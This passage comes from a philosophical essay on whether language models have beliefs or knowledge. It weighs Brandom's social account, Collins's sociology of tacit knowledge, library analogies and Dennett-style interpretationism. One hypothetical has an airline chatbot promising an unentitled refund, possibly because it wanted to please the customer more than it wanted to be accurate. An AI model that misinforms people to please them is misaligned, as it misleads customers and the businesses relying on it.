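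Two further prompts tested this position. One asked Claude to reconsider its position using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The new answer called manipulative targeting a serious risk but kept the conclusion, because governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies design products to exploit loneliness, the appeal to free choice needs revising, and the answer did not revise it. The other prompt told Claude to assume that long-term studies show that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged the conflict and said that severe, widespread harm would make a ban easier to defend, but it did not withdraw the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would involve without fully making one.

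The exchange is weak evidence for this. The prompt contained a stipulated finding but no study to support it, and a careful person might also have answered conditionally. Muhammad did not give people the same prompts, and concedes that many of them might respond as Claude did. *Large Language Epistemology* doubted that chatbots have beliefs on the grounds that they give up claims too easily, whereas the complaint here is that Claude held on for too long. Brandom's standard requires revising a claim when there is a reason to, and only then. Measuring that would require many exchanges with both good and bad challenges.

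Muhammad's better argument does not depend on the test. When people fail to revise a claim, others can remind them of it the next week, and they are then bound by the correction they make. Claude is not bound by what it said, and it is mostly the reader who connects one answer with the next. If that is right, even a perfect retraction would not have been enough.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, likewise argues that performance alone can never be sufficient. The commentary develops a paper arguing that language models remain outside the practices in which people hold one another to reasons. Sambrotta's argument rests on the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it. A toddler who happens to push a chess bishop diagonally five times has conformed to the rule. If he then pushes it sideways, he breaks a pattern but doesn't make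 an illegal move, because he was never playing chess. Sambrotta thinks that language models conform to the rules of reasoning in this way. Children learn to speak among adults who hold them to what they say, while models learn which words tend to follow which, so their outputs are simulations of assertion.

Sambrotta rejects the alternative that a chatbot could be asserting things on someone else's behalf, because usually no identifiable person is responsible for the content. Sambrotta also rejects the comparison of chatbots to young children who have partly learned to assert, arguing that chatbots respond to norms about words but not to norms about reasons.

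The appeal to statistics is the weakest part of this case. A description of the neurons in Bob's brain would not include norms either, and Brandom does not look for them there. If people acquire commitments by taking part in a practice, then whether a model has commitments depends on whether it takes part too, and the statistics of its training do not settle that.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, find Brandom's theory much more favorable to language models. They point out that a theory that explains meaning by speakers' intentions cannot be applied to a model until we decide whether it has intentions. Brandom explains meaning by the norms and inferences that govern sentences, so they can use his theory and remain neutral about mental states. They think it suits networks that produce meaningful language without representing an external world.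 They also propose that truth, for such a model, is a matter of consensus, shaped partly by people's ratings of its answers during training.

This conflicts less with Sambrotta than it seems to. Sambrotta's theory is about what a model's sentences mean, and it could be true whether or not the model believes any of them. It also uses only part of Brandom's theory. Brandom holds that sentences have their inferential roles because people commit themselves by using them, so a sceptic can reply that the model's sentences have the meaning we gave them.

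Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a middle position that distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. When a model produces "The capital of France is Paris", users can infer that Paris is in France and rule out Lyon as the capital, and the model adjusts when someone corrects it. Leighton counts this as real participation in language, but denies that the model is a responsible agent, because it does not treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it to account. Even this permissive account attributes no beliefs to BOT, because Leighton assumes that language models form none.

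### What it takes to be answerable

Brandom holds that there would be no commitments if nobody treated anybody as committed. It doesn't follow that Alice could make BOT a believer just by holding it to its answer. If she scolded a parrot for contradicting itself, the parrot would be no more committed than before, even if a crowd joined in. Brandom expressly denies that the community is privileged over individuals. Parents do treat toddlers as though they had made claims, and this is probably part of how children learn to make them. But the children come to take part themselves, by defending or retracting what they said and pointing out their parents' mistakes.

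Current assistants do some of this within a conversation. An assistant can point out that Alice has contradicted herself, or withdraw an answer and correct whatever depended on it. If Bob forgets a claim he made, he is still bound by it, and when Alice reminds him, the person who made the claim is there to answer for it. But if the assistant's app stores nothing and Alice opens a new conversation, it is unclear whether she is addressing the same speaker, particularly if beliefs belong to an instance and not to the network. In practice, people often hold someone else responsible, as when a customer misled about refunds by an airline's chatbot complains to the airline.

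A related objection is that someone with nothing to lose cannot be answerable. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose work Sambrotta discusses, treat being open to sanctions as a constraint on what can count as assertion. But the sanction may not have to matter to the one who receives it. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom allows for sanctions that consist only in a loss of standing. For example, people can sanction the boy who cried wolf by no longer listening to him, without also hurting him.

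Alice can stop listening to BOT in the same way, but she can also stop consulting a broken thermometer. The boy differs from the thermometer because he can understand why people no longer listen and try to win back their trust. A machine would likewise have to notice that it had lost someone's trust, connect the loss with what it had said, and change what it says in response. It is not obvious that it would also have to suffer. People who think that only beings with interests of their own can be answerable will require more, but they need an argument about interests that scorekeeping does not include.

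### Whether belief carries norms at all

Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that if belief is subject to a norm, usually taken to be that one ought not to believe what is false, then language models cannot have beliefs, given their structure. She means this to hold whether the norm is trivial or purely conceptual, as some philosophers think, or has real authority over believers, as others do. Her conclusion is conditional, so someone can avoid it by denying that belief has norms of its own, as some philosophers do.

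Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies this. He agrees that true beliefs are often valuable, and that doctors, for instance, have a moral duty to find out what cures diseases. But he thinks the reasons for seeking truth are always moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. If someone has a false belief about the number of blades of grass on a lawn, keeps it to himself and never acts on it, Papineau sees nothing wrong with that. We might still call the belief unjustified, but he compares this to calling a chess move the best one. A player who doesn't care about winning, and whose opponent would be very upset to lose, may have no reason to make the best move.

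Papineau's opponents reply that a norm of truth is part of what makes a state a belief. In response, he imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose states track the truth, arise from perception and guide action just as beliefs do. Their society, however, has no general requirement that these states be true. If "belief" applies only where there is such a requirement, schmelievers have no beliefs. Papineau says they have a different practice from ours and need not be doing anything wrong. He also doubts that our concept of belief is so restrictive. If it isn't, the lack of such a norm is no reason to deny that a machine has beliefs.

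Brandom is less exposed to this argument. The schmeliever example is a reply to those who think that a norm distinguishes believing from other attitudes, such as hoping, whereas Brandom holds that norms give beliefs their content. On content, Papineau refers to his own earlier paper and notes that rival theories explain it by causes or by history. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, challenges Brandom more directly. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier argues that this comparison cannot be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. If Laurier is right, Brandom needs another way to distinguish being committed to a claim from merely being disposed to make it, which is the distinction he uses to exclude the parrot.

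Even if belief doesn't depend on norms, BOT might not be a believer. Papineau explains belief by its biological function, which is to carry information that helps a creature choose actions that will satisfy its desires. He allows that such functions can come from selection within a single lifetime as well as from genes, so one might argue that training gives a network's states functions too. But the network would also need something like desires that this information could help satisfy. An AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps comes closer to having them than a program that answers one question about Burundi.

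## The argument that knowledge belongs to communities

Like Brandom, the sociologist Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, thinks that AI systems lack something people get from living among others. Brandom's argument is about status, so it applies even to a machine whose answers are all correct, whereas Collins expects machines to make mistakes because of what they lack.

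### What a group knows

People can do many things they cannot fully explain, an ability known as tacit knowledge. Some of it is tacit only by accident. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes an early type of laser that many scientists tried to build from circuit diagrams. Because the capacitor was heavy, they put it on the bench, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied that group's practice of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the laser. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential. People could copy the arrangement before they understood why it mattered, and once they understood, they could write it down for anyone to read.

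In Collins's view, people can acquire collective tacit knowledge only by living in a group. A soldier can salute by making the same movement every time, but a greeting has to change with the person and the occasion. The same gesture may be friendly in one setting and hostile or mad in another, and what counts as right depends on a society's changing practices. Collins therefore holds that knowledge is a property of groups and that individuals draw on it as members. He compares a person to a thermometer in a liquid. Just as the reading depends on the liquid's temperature, a person's fluency in a language depends on the society around her.

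Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" for something wholly inside an individual. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense Martin Davies introduced, which requires internal states with content, structure and a systematic causal role. Davies himself denied that neural networks have it. Even if Budding is right, a model may not have learned what a particular group knows, so the argument does not directly challenge Collins.

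### Why reading the internet is not an upbringing

Collins divides socialisation, the process by which people become members of groups, into three stages. In primary socialisation, at home, small children learn to speak and acquire their first moral ideas. At school they learn to read and write, and later they may learn a specialist language and skills through higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model starts partway through the school stage, with written language, and learns only from what is on the internet.

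Collins thinks the missing first stage matters because it is where children learn what truth is. A parent calls a rattle a "rattle" every time. If she called it "dog" one day and "mother" the next, the child would never learn to name things, and perhaps never learn that there is a stable world to be right or wrong about. A family can provide this consistency because it is small and the child hears few other people. The internet contains opinions of every kind, and a model calculates probabilities from all of them. This works very well for learning English, since nearly everyone who writes in English online is fluent, but less well for learning what is true, because those writers disagree.

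Collins argues that consciousness does not explain the difference between children and models. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the internet. Although she is conscious, he thinks she would not form a stable picture of the world either.

Collins admits that he is speculating about infants, and this part of his account is doubtful. The five-month-olds in Wynn's experiment could not yet talk, but they apparently expected hidden toys to stay where they were. So a sense of a stable world probably does not come from hearing consistent names. If it comes from dealing with objects, then part of what a language model lacks is contact with the world rather than an upbringing.

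Developers also give models some guidance by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and compares the programmers to surrogate parents. He thinks it differs from correcting a child, because a child already has a basic idea of truth to build on.

Collins does not think a machine would need much of a body. He is not a physicist, but he has spent 45 years among the physicists who detect gravitational waves, and he has twice passed a test of answering questions as one of them would. He concludes that enough immersion in a group's talk can substitute for taking part in its practical work. This should encourage anyone building a system that uses only language, provided the system has access to the talk of the right people.

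### The paper that ten physicists ignored

Collins's main example of collective tacit knowledge comes from those physicists. Late in 2010, a physicist he calls John Clapham sent him a paper arguing that the main instruments for detecting gravitational waves could not work. These instruments, such as LIGO in the United States, send laser light through a vacuum. Clapham claimed that the effect would appear only if the light travelled through a certain kind of material. If he was right, an international project costing about a billion dollars could never have succeeded. He worked in a university physics department, and a physics journal had published the paper.

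Collins emailed the paper and a questionnaire to a dozen scientists in the field, and ten replied. He published the study as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (2014), and an earlier working paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, gives the answers in detail. None of the ten had heard of the paper or intended to study it further. Eight did not know the journal, nine did not know the author, and only two would ask anyone else's opinion. One called the paper "professionally done", while another saw "markers of 'crankness'" all over it.

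Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The physicists did not know the journal, the author or his earlier work. They also mentioned the paper's style, the author's thin record, a journal whose contributors cited one another, and a type of argument against relativity that they considered long settled. Collins added that their training had taught them to pay attention to some journals and not others. He and Thorne argue that nearly all these judgements are tacit, that scientists learn to make them mainly by talking in small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

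The list does not fully support this. An author's record, a journal's history and the pattern of citations are available in writing, and some of the physicists looked up Clapham or the journal on the web. An agent with a search tool could do the same. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might find similar criteria by chance, but they doubt anyone could say where to set the threshold. Their own paper, for example, cites Collins many times, and they hope readers will not dismiss it for that. A rule against everything unusual would also exclude every new idea. Physicists investigated some strange claims by Joseph Weber, whose early work had started the field, before rejecting them. The experts' judgement is therefore more than a checklist, but this does not show that people can learn it only through conversation.

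### What the models were asked

Collins and Thorne did not give Clapham's paper to any language model, so their work does not directly compare the models with the physicists. They asked the models two other questions.

One question was "Do vaccines cause autism?" Collins and Thorne say they put it to 18 models, though their table lists 19. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and all of them answered no. Collins and Thorne explain that the written consensus on this question is now strong enough for models to follow, perhaps with some help from developers.

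The other question, from the last week of April 2025, was a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. She picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch. She should switch to box B, because the chance that the car is in A is still one in three, so the chance that it is in B is two in three.

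Collins and Thorne set the game in a world where only a few people had survived an apocalypse. All 20 models they tested, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude and DeepSeek R1, advised the contestant to switch. Some answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none raised the possibility that it might change what she wanted. After the original puzzle was explained to them, ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat. In that case she should keep box A, which has a two in three chance of containing one.

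The contrast is striking but slightly less sharp than it looks. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the fourteen human replies, one of which was just "yes", the same answer the models gave. People who have just heard the standard solution may also suspect that a new version has a catch. Models have also changed a great deal since April 2025.

A later test is even harder to interpret. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, told a panel of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write this up for a physics journal. No neutron star can be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO could not detect such a heavy system because the signal's frequency would be too low. One or two models noticed the first problem, and none noticed the second. The limit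 on neutron stars is in textbooks, so missing it does not show a lack of expert conversation. The models may have just followed instructions. When the researchers asked the standard GPT-5.1 direct physics questions, two physicists gave most of its answers at least seven out of ten.

### A prediction that can fail

Collins and Thorne leave open whether language models understand anything in the way people do. They ask how well models can imitate people, and they predict that models will fail on new kinds of question that nobody has discussed in writing. Good answers to such questions would count against their prediction. By contrast, no answer from BOT could refute Sambrotta's claim that performance alone is never sufficient for assertion. For the same reason, a machine's failures do not support that claim.

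Collins and Thorne's prediction is still harder to refute than it seems. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall game with glass doors, so the contestant could see the car, and it still recommended switching. A year or so later it got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed Fraser's version online by then, or that developers had added the answer by hand. They expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two for the same reasons. So a model's later success on a published puzzle cannot show whether it has learned to reason or has only learned the answer.

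A fair test needs puzzles that nobody has published. Collins once tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit they do not know how. This is only one case, but their theory makes such a success surprising.

Collins responds similarly to a referee who reported that a newer ChatGPT no longer invented titles for Collins's books. He replies that developers could have added a program that checks titles against a list, which would stop the invented titles without fixing the underlying fault. This is reasonable, but it means that good answers count against his view only if we also know something about how the system produced them.

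### Judgement in research

A study of AI research agents comes closer to testing the skill that Clapham's readers showed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, web access and the means to run experiments. It could not look up the human researchers' findings because they were not yet public. Some of those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

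They rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents did all the engineering, but they tested their ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the ambitious ideas too early. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same faults appeared.

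The strongest support for Collins comes from how the agents handled the AI reviews they obtained of their own drafts. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with numerous minor points. The agents gave all of these points similar weight and responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats. Their failure to see which criticisms were fatal to the paper is quite close to lacking the physicists' sense of what to take seriously.

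However, the study was not designed to show that a lack of socialisation caused this. The agents also forgot instructions and stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, faults that have little to do with expert conversation. The researchers disagree about whether the main problem was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or getting stuck on an idea. They studied only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and no human newcomers attempted the same task. The reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, which counts against Collins. Finding a promising approach to an open question should require tacit knowledge if anything does, and the agents did this without joining the researchers' conversations.

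Experts in the same community may also agree less than the fringe-paper study suggests. All ten physicists dismissed Clapham's paper, but Kirgis and colleagues report that when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This is partly because many reviewers are not experts on the papers they receive. Recognising a fringe paper is also easier than ranking competent ones.

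AI systems have done much better in mathematics. In AlphaEvolve, one of the systems that Kirgis and colleagues list, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator tests them. The system has reportedly produced improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. If they are genuine, nobody had written them down before. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models fail as soon as written discussion runs out.

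Collins and Thorne allow an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Machines may contribute a great deal there. Their example is molecular biology, but much of mathematics seems to qualify too, since mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. But if a field can be called hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, no evidence would count against the prediction. Collins and Thorne therefore need to say in advance which fields qualify, for example by separating tasks that a program can score from tasks that need an expert's judgement. The results from 2026 fit that division fairly well, but they do not show that socialisation explains it.

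### How a machine might join a community

Collins leaves open the possibility that machines could be socialised. In 2024 he suggested that a machine might have to grow up in a family, as researchers once tried to have the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky do. It would need to understand speech and recognise objects, abilities that he thought "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology". He added that even this might not work. Collins and Thorne also imagine a language model that learns from the talk of gravitational-wave physicists, as Collins did. Like him, it would still lack a general training in physics. They describe themselves as analysts, not prophets, and accept that future developments could overturn their arguments.

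For Collins, socialisation is the only way we know of to acquire certain kinds of knowledge. If a machine acquired the same abilities another way, his argument would give us no reason to deny that it had them. His argument also doesn't imply that present models know nothing. People have often written down where Burundi is, and Collins gives no reason to expect BOT to get it wrong. He needs a further claim to deny that BOT *knows* the answer. He and Thorne come close to making one when they conclude that the intelligence is in the humans and that language models are becoming better than people at librarianship.

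### A library that writes new sentences

Other writers compare the model to the library itself. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, like writing and print, let people use what others have found out. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shanahan makes a similar point in his remark about encyclopedias.

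Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know and want, though none of them knows all of it, and nobody thinks the price has beliefs. A technology can therefore carry more information than any one person has without knowing anything. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not find things out as people do, but they think current systems are very far from doing so.

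Unlike libraries, which contain sentences that people wrote, language models produce sentences that nobody has written. If a model has no beliefs or intentions, it is unclear how its new sentences can mean anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first solve this problem for the library view, which they call bibliotechnism, and then raise a harder one.

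Suppose a faulty photocopier accidentally copies a page containing the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The copy still refers to Shakespeare because a chain of causes connects it to someone who wrote about him. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. Now suppose a simple program replaces the name and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it. Its words get their meaning from earlier uses, and its structure comes from the original sentence.

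If a program that picked words at random happened to print the sentence about Shakespeare, the order of the words would be an accident, as if the wind had blown sand into the shape of letters. Language models are more like the program that swaps names. They produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text that people wrote, and they would presumably produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. So a model can write new and meaningful sentences without believing or intending anything.

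### Marion Starlight

This works for new sentences made of familiar words, but new names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about that person under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so it could not have inherited its reference from an earlier use.

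In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, invent names for its parts and use those names to describe it, so both the names and the things named would be new. Lederman and Mahowald expected that models could do this but did not establish how reliably.

The natural explanation is that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Someone who thinks that models have no intentions must find the relevant intentions in people instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

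- **The people who rated answers during training.** Their ratings may have tied the model's words to the world. But Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without this training could do the task almost as well.
- **The developers.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant its readings to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
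- **The user.** Whoever asked for the name may have meant it to refer to the person the text describes. But a random process could produce the same prompt, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Perhaps the name refers to Robespierre because readers would take it that way. Lederman and Mahowald find this reply the most promising, but they point out that readers can also make sense of letters written by the wind, which mean nothing.

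A defender could also deny that the invented names refer to anything, but would then have to say that a text that seems to be about Robespierre is not about him.

The appeal to the user is stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow. In the actual case, someone asked for the name and planned to guess who it was. Their objection relies on a prompt that nobody wrote, and it is far from obvious that the answer would then refer to anyone. The description also explains much of how the name refers to Robespierre, because readers can identify him from phrases that already have a meaning, such as "Committee of Public Safety". GPT-4 also credited Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate, which fits the Abbé Sieyès better, but he survived the Revolution. We settle on Robespierre because he fits best overall, which we can do without knowing what GPT-4 intended, if it intended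 anything.

But Lederman and Mahowald also argue that if GPT-4 intends the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict how it would answer more questions about her, such as where she was born or who her allies were. Comparing GPT-4 to a library does not help us predict these answers.

The comparison fits the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues less well. One of them ran an experiment and found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely. The human reviewers thought this potentially interesting. The agent got the result from its own experiment, not from a text someone had written. A defender could reply that a telescope also provides new information, yet only the astronomer comes to know anything. Unlike a telescope, though, these agents dropped hypotheses after failed tests and tried others.

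Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the library view needs a new complication for each such case, we should prefer the simpler explanation that the system has beliefs and intentions of its own. One could reply that an explanation can be useful without being literally true, but interpretationists such as Dennett deny that this is possible for belief.

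## The view that belief is a pattern in what a system says and does

Dennett refused to separate useful ascriptions of belief from true ones because he thought that to be a believer is to behave as those ascriptions predict. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), quotes his instructions for taking the intentional stance. We first decide to treat something as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and after that what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

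Suppose Bob is driving from Rwanda to see a friend in Burundi. If Alice assumes that he wants to get there and believes that Burundi is to the south, she can predict, without knowing anything about his brain, that he will turn south at a junction she has never seen, ask for directions if the road bends north, and be annoyed by a sign for Uganda. Dennett argued that this pattern is a fact about Bob. Someone who could calculate every movement of Bob's muscles, but had no concept of belief, would not see what the turn, the question and the annoyance have in common. So on Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*).

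According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald state it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition and apples do not. The theory does not require consciousness, intelligence or any particular internal state. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a human instinct that misfires on chatbots, and says there are no beliefs inside a language model. People may have such an instinct, but Dennett's test is whether the predictions made by taking the stance come true. Interpretationists also need not expect to find a belief by looking inside the system.

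To apply the theory to ChatGPT, we have to ask what it wants as well as what it believes, because we can't predict its behaviour from either alone. A natural hypothesis is that it wants to give the user a helpful answer and believes roughly what well-informed people believe. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), say the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find how such systems play games suggestive, since playing well seems to take planning, but they don't think the evidence is decisive.

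### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. On this view, whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. She may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. But if she has enough of these tendencies across a wide variety of situations, she has the belief, and "There is nothing more to it."

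He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain presumably makes her outgoing, but someone with a very different brain who was just as outgoing would be just as extraverted. He also asks what we want the word "believe" for. Imagine people who act, feel and reason as we do but have a different internal architecture. If we called their states something other than beliefs, we would soon want a third word covering both theirs and ours, and we would use that word most, because we seldom know how a new acquaintance works inside. This is a good argument about which word would be useful but a weaker one about what "believe" means now, as he partly acknowledges when he says that the ordinary concept contains conflicting strands.

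Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so on his own view a system with no experience could at best be an in-between case of a believer. He doubts that researchers will agree any time soon about which AI systems are conscious. He therefore introduces "belief\*", which leaves experience out. (Brandom's asterisk is different: it marks derived beliefs.) Applied to BOT, his conditions for believing\* that Burundi is south of Rwanda would be roughly these:

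- BOT consistently gives this answer when someone asks.
- It often relies on the fact when it is relevant to another question, such as which way to drive.
- It rarely denies the fact or claims not to know.
- It draws obvious conclusions from this together with its other beliefs\*.
- All this is fairly stable unless BOT receives new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought language models did not meet such conditions in general. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then wrote out the sequence and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he thought models were stable enough on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to have beliefs\* about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now old, and the boundary between what models do and don't have beliefs\* about has probably moved, though he expects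 it to remain blurred.

He thinks robots will make such talk practically unavoidable. Suppose a nursing robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes back to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. He predicts that if people keep talking this way, they will stop pronouncing the asterisk, and "believe" will come to apply literally to such robots.

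### Taking the remarks at face value

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) conclude that we can already call ChatGPT, without qualification, a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against existing theories of mind, whereas Cappelen and Dever start with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then rely on the connections between mental states, since something that answers a question presumably has a view about the answer and some aim in giving it.

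Cappelen and Dever devote much of their case to answering quick objections to this, such as the claim that a language model is "just" autocomplete. They point out that "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" does not imply that he is just a basketball player, and that a van Gogh is pigment in oil without being only that. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, identify a similar mistake, treating the task that shaped a network as a complete description of what the network does. Cappelen and Dever also object to inferring from a model's strange errors that it has no mind, since small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Such errors don't rule out a mind, but if a belief is a pattern, enough errors about a subject do count against having beliefs about that subject. Schwitzgebel uses the periodic table in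 this way.

Cappelen and Dever also deny that people speak loosely when they say that ChatGPT understands or knows something. One of their arguments is that people tend to retract loose talk when corrected. For example, someone who says that it is three o'clock will normally take it back if a listener points out that it is two minutes past three. Alice would surely take back her remark that her phone "thinks" it is in the car park. It is less obvious that she would take back "BOT knew", though Shanahan hopes that she would be more careful once she understood how BOT works.

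Mallory (2023) proposes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that users may instead be playing a game of make-believe. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who are pretending can stop, and can make things up, in ways that chatbot users cannot. For example, Alice cannot decide what BOT answers the way a child pretending that a banana is a phone can decide what the caller says.

Even if these replies succeed, they show only what people mean. People who said that the sun goes round the Earth meant it literally and were wrong. Brandom's followers also dispute the starting observation, since Sambrotta would say that ChatGPT produces something that looks like an answer. Cappelen and Dever accuse sceptics of begging the question if they assume from the start that models cannot answer anything. That is fair, but a sceptic can object in the same way to assuming that models can.

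### Why the believer need not belong to a community

None of these views requires a believer to belong to a community. Schwitzgebel points out that, for an interpretationist, something made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like a person who believed this. It would not need an upbringing or friends. Many of the relevant dispositions involve other people, such as the disposition to tell someone, but a castaway can have them with no one to tell. The walker on the hillside, who revised her opinion about the tree, fits the pattern of a believer even if she has always been alone.

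Interpretationism is not a social theory, even though it mentions interpreters, because a system can have beliefs without anyone interpreting it. Davidson imagines an interpreter who works out a stranger's beliefs from his behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers compares this with David Lewis's version, which starts from the physical facts about the stranger. If every interpreter vanished, BOT's behaviour would still fit the pattern, whereas on Brandom's account BOT would lose even its derived beliefs. Davidson was an interpretationist himself, but he needed the separate argument about triangulation to conclude that a solitary creature has no thoughts.

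Community could still matter because words may depend on it for their meaning. Schwitzgebel says that a believer's history matters only if a system needs the right history to have the dispositions at all, as it does on some theories of meaning. If BOT's sentences meant nothing, it would not be disposed to say *that* Burundi is south of Rwanda, only to produce a string of letters. But as Lederman and Mahowald argue, a machine's words can inherit meaning from the people who used them before. So BOT may depend on a community of speakers for the meaning of its words without being a member of that community.

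Cappelen and Dever can therefore accept Alice's claim that BOT knew the answer. Dennett would want to know what else her claim lets us predict about BOT, because one correct answer is hardly a pattern. Her claim becomes more plausible if BOT also gives the right direction for the drive and rejects a map with Uganda in the south. Schwitzgebel would run much the same checks before attributing a belief\* to BOT. If BOT passes, knowledge further requires only that the answer is true and that BOT is reliable about such things, and neither condition requires BOT to have social relationships.

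### Quasi-belief

Chalmers has proposed a way to use most of this without first settling what belief is. In a 2025 paper and a Simons Foundation talk, both titled *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system with the corresponding belief. The interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Interpretationists (Chalmers calls them interpretivists) define belief in the same way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and does not say whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

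Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund he isn't entitled to. It may have quasi-believed that the ticket was refundable, or it may have quasi-believed that the ticket wasn't refundable but had a stronger quasi-desire to please him. The airline needs to know which, because correcting the chatbot's information would solve only the first problem. Brandom and Dennett could both help investigate this, although they would disagree about whether the chatbot believed anything.

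The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief lacks anything needed for belief. Interpretationists say it lacks nothing. Someone who accepts the social requirement can agree with every ascription of quasi-belief to BOT and still say that BOT lacks answerability, or a history among speakers. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog essay, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide between these views. It adds that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them. DeVita complains that quasi-beliefs are psychological in name only. Since Chalmers designed the term to be neutral, this complaint is a reason to go on to ask whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, but hardly a reason to avoid the term. The main danger is that people will start to use "quasi-belief" to mean "not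 really a belief", which would assume an answer to the question the term was meant to postpone.

### Thermostats, vacuum cleaners and a machine with every answer

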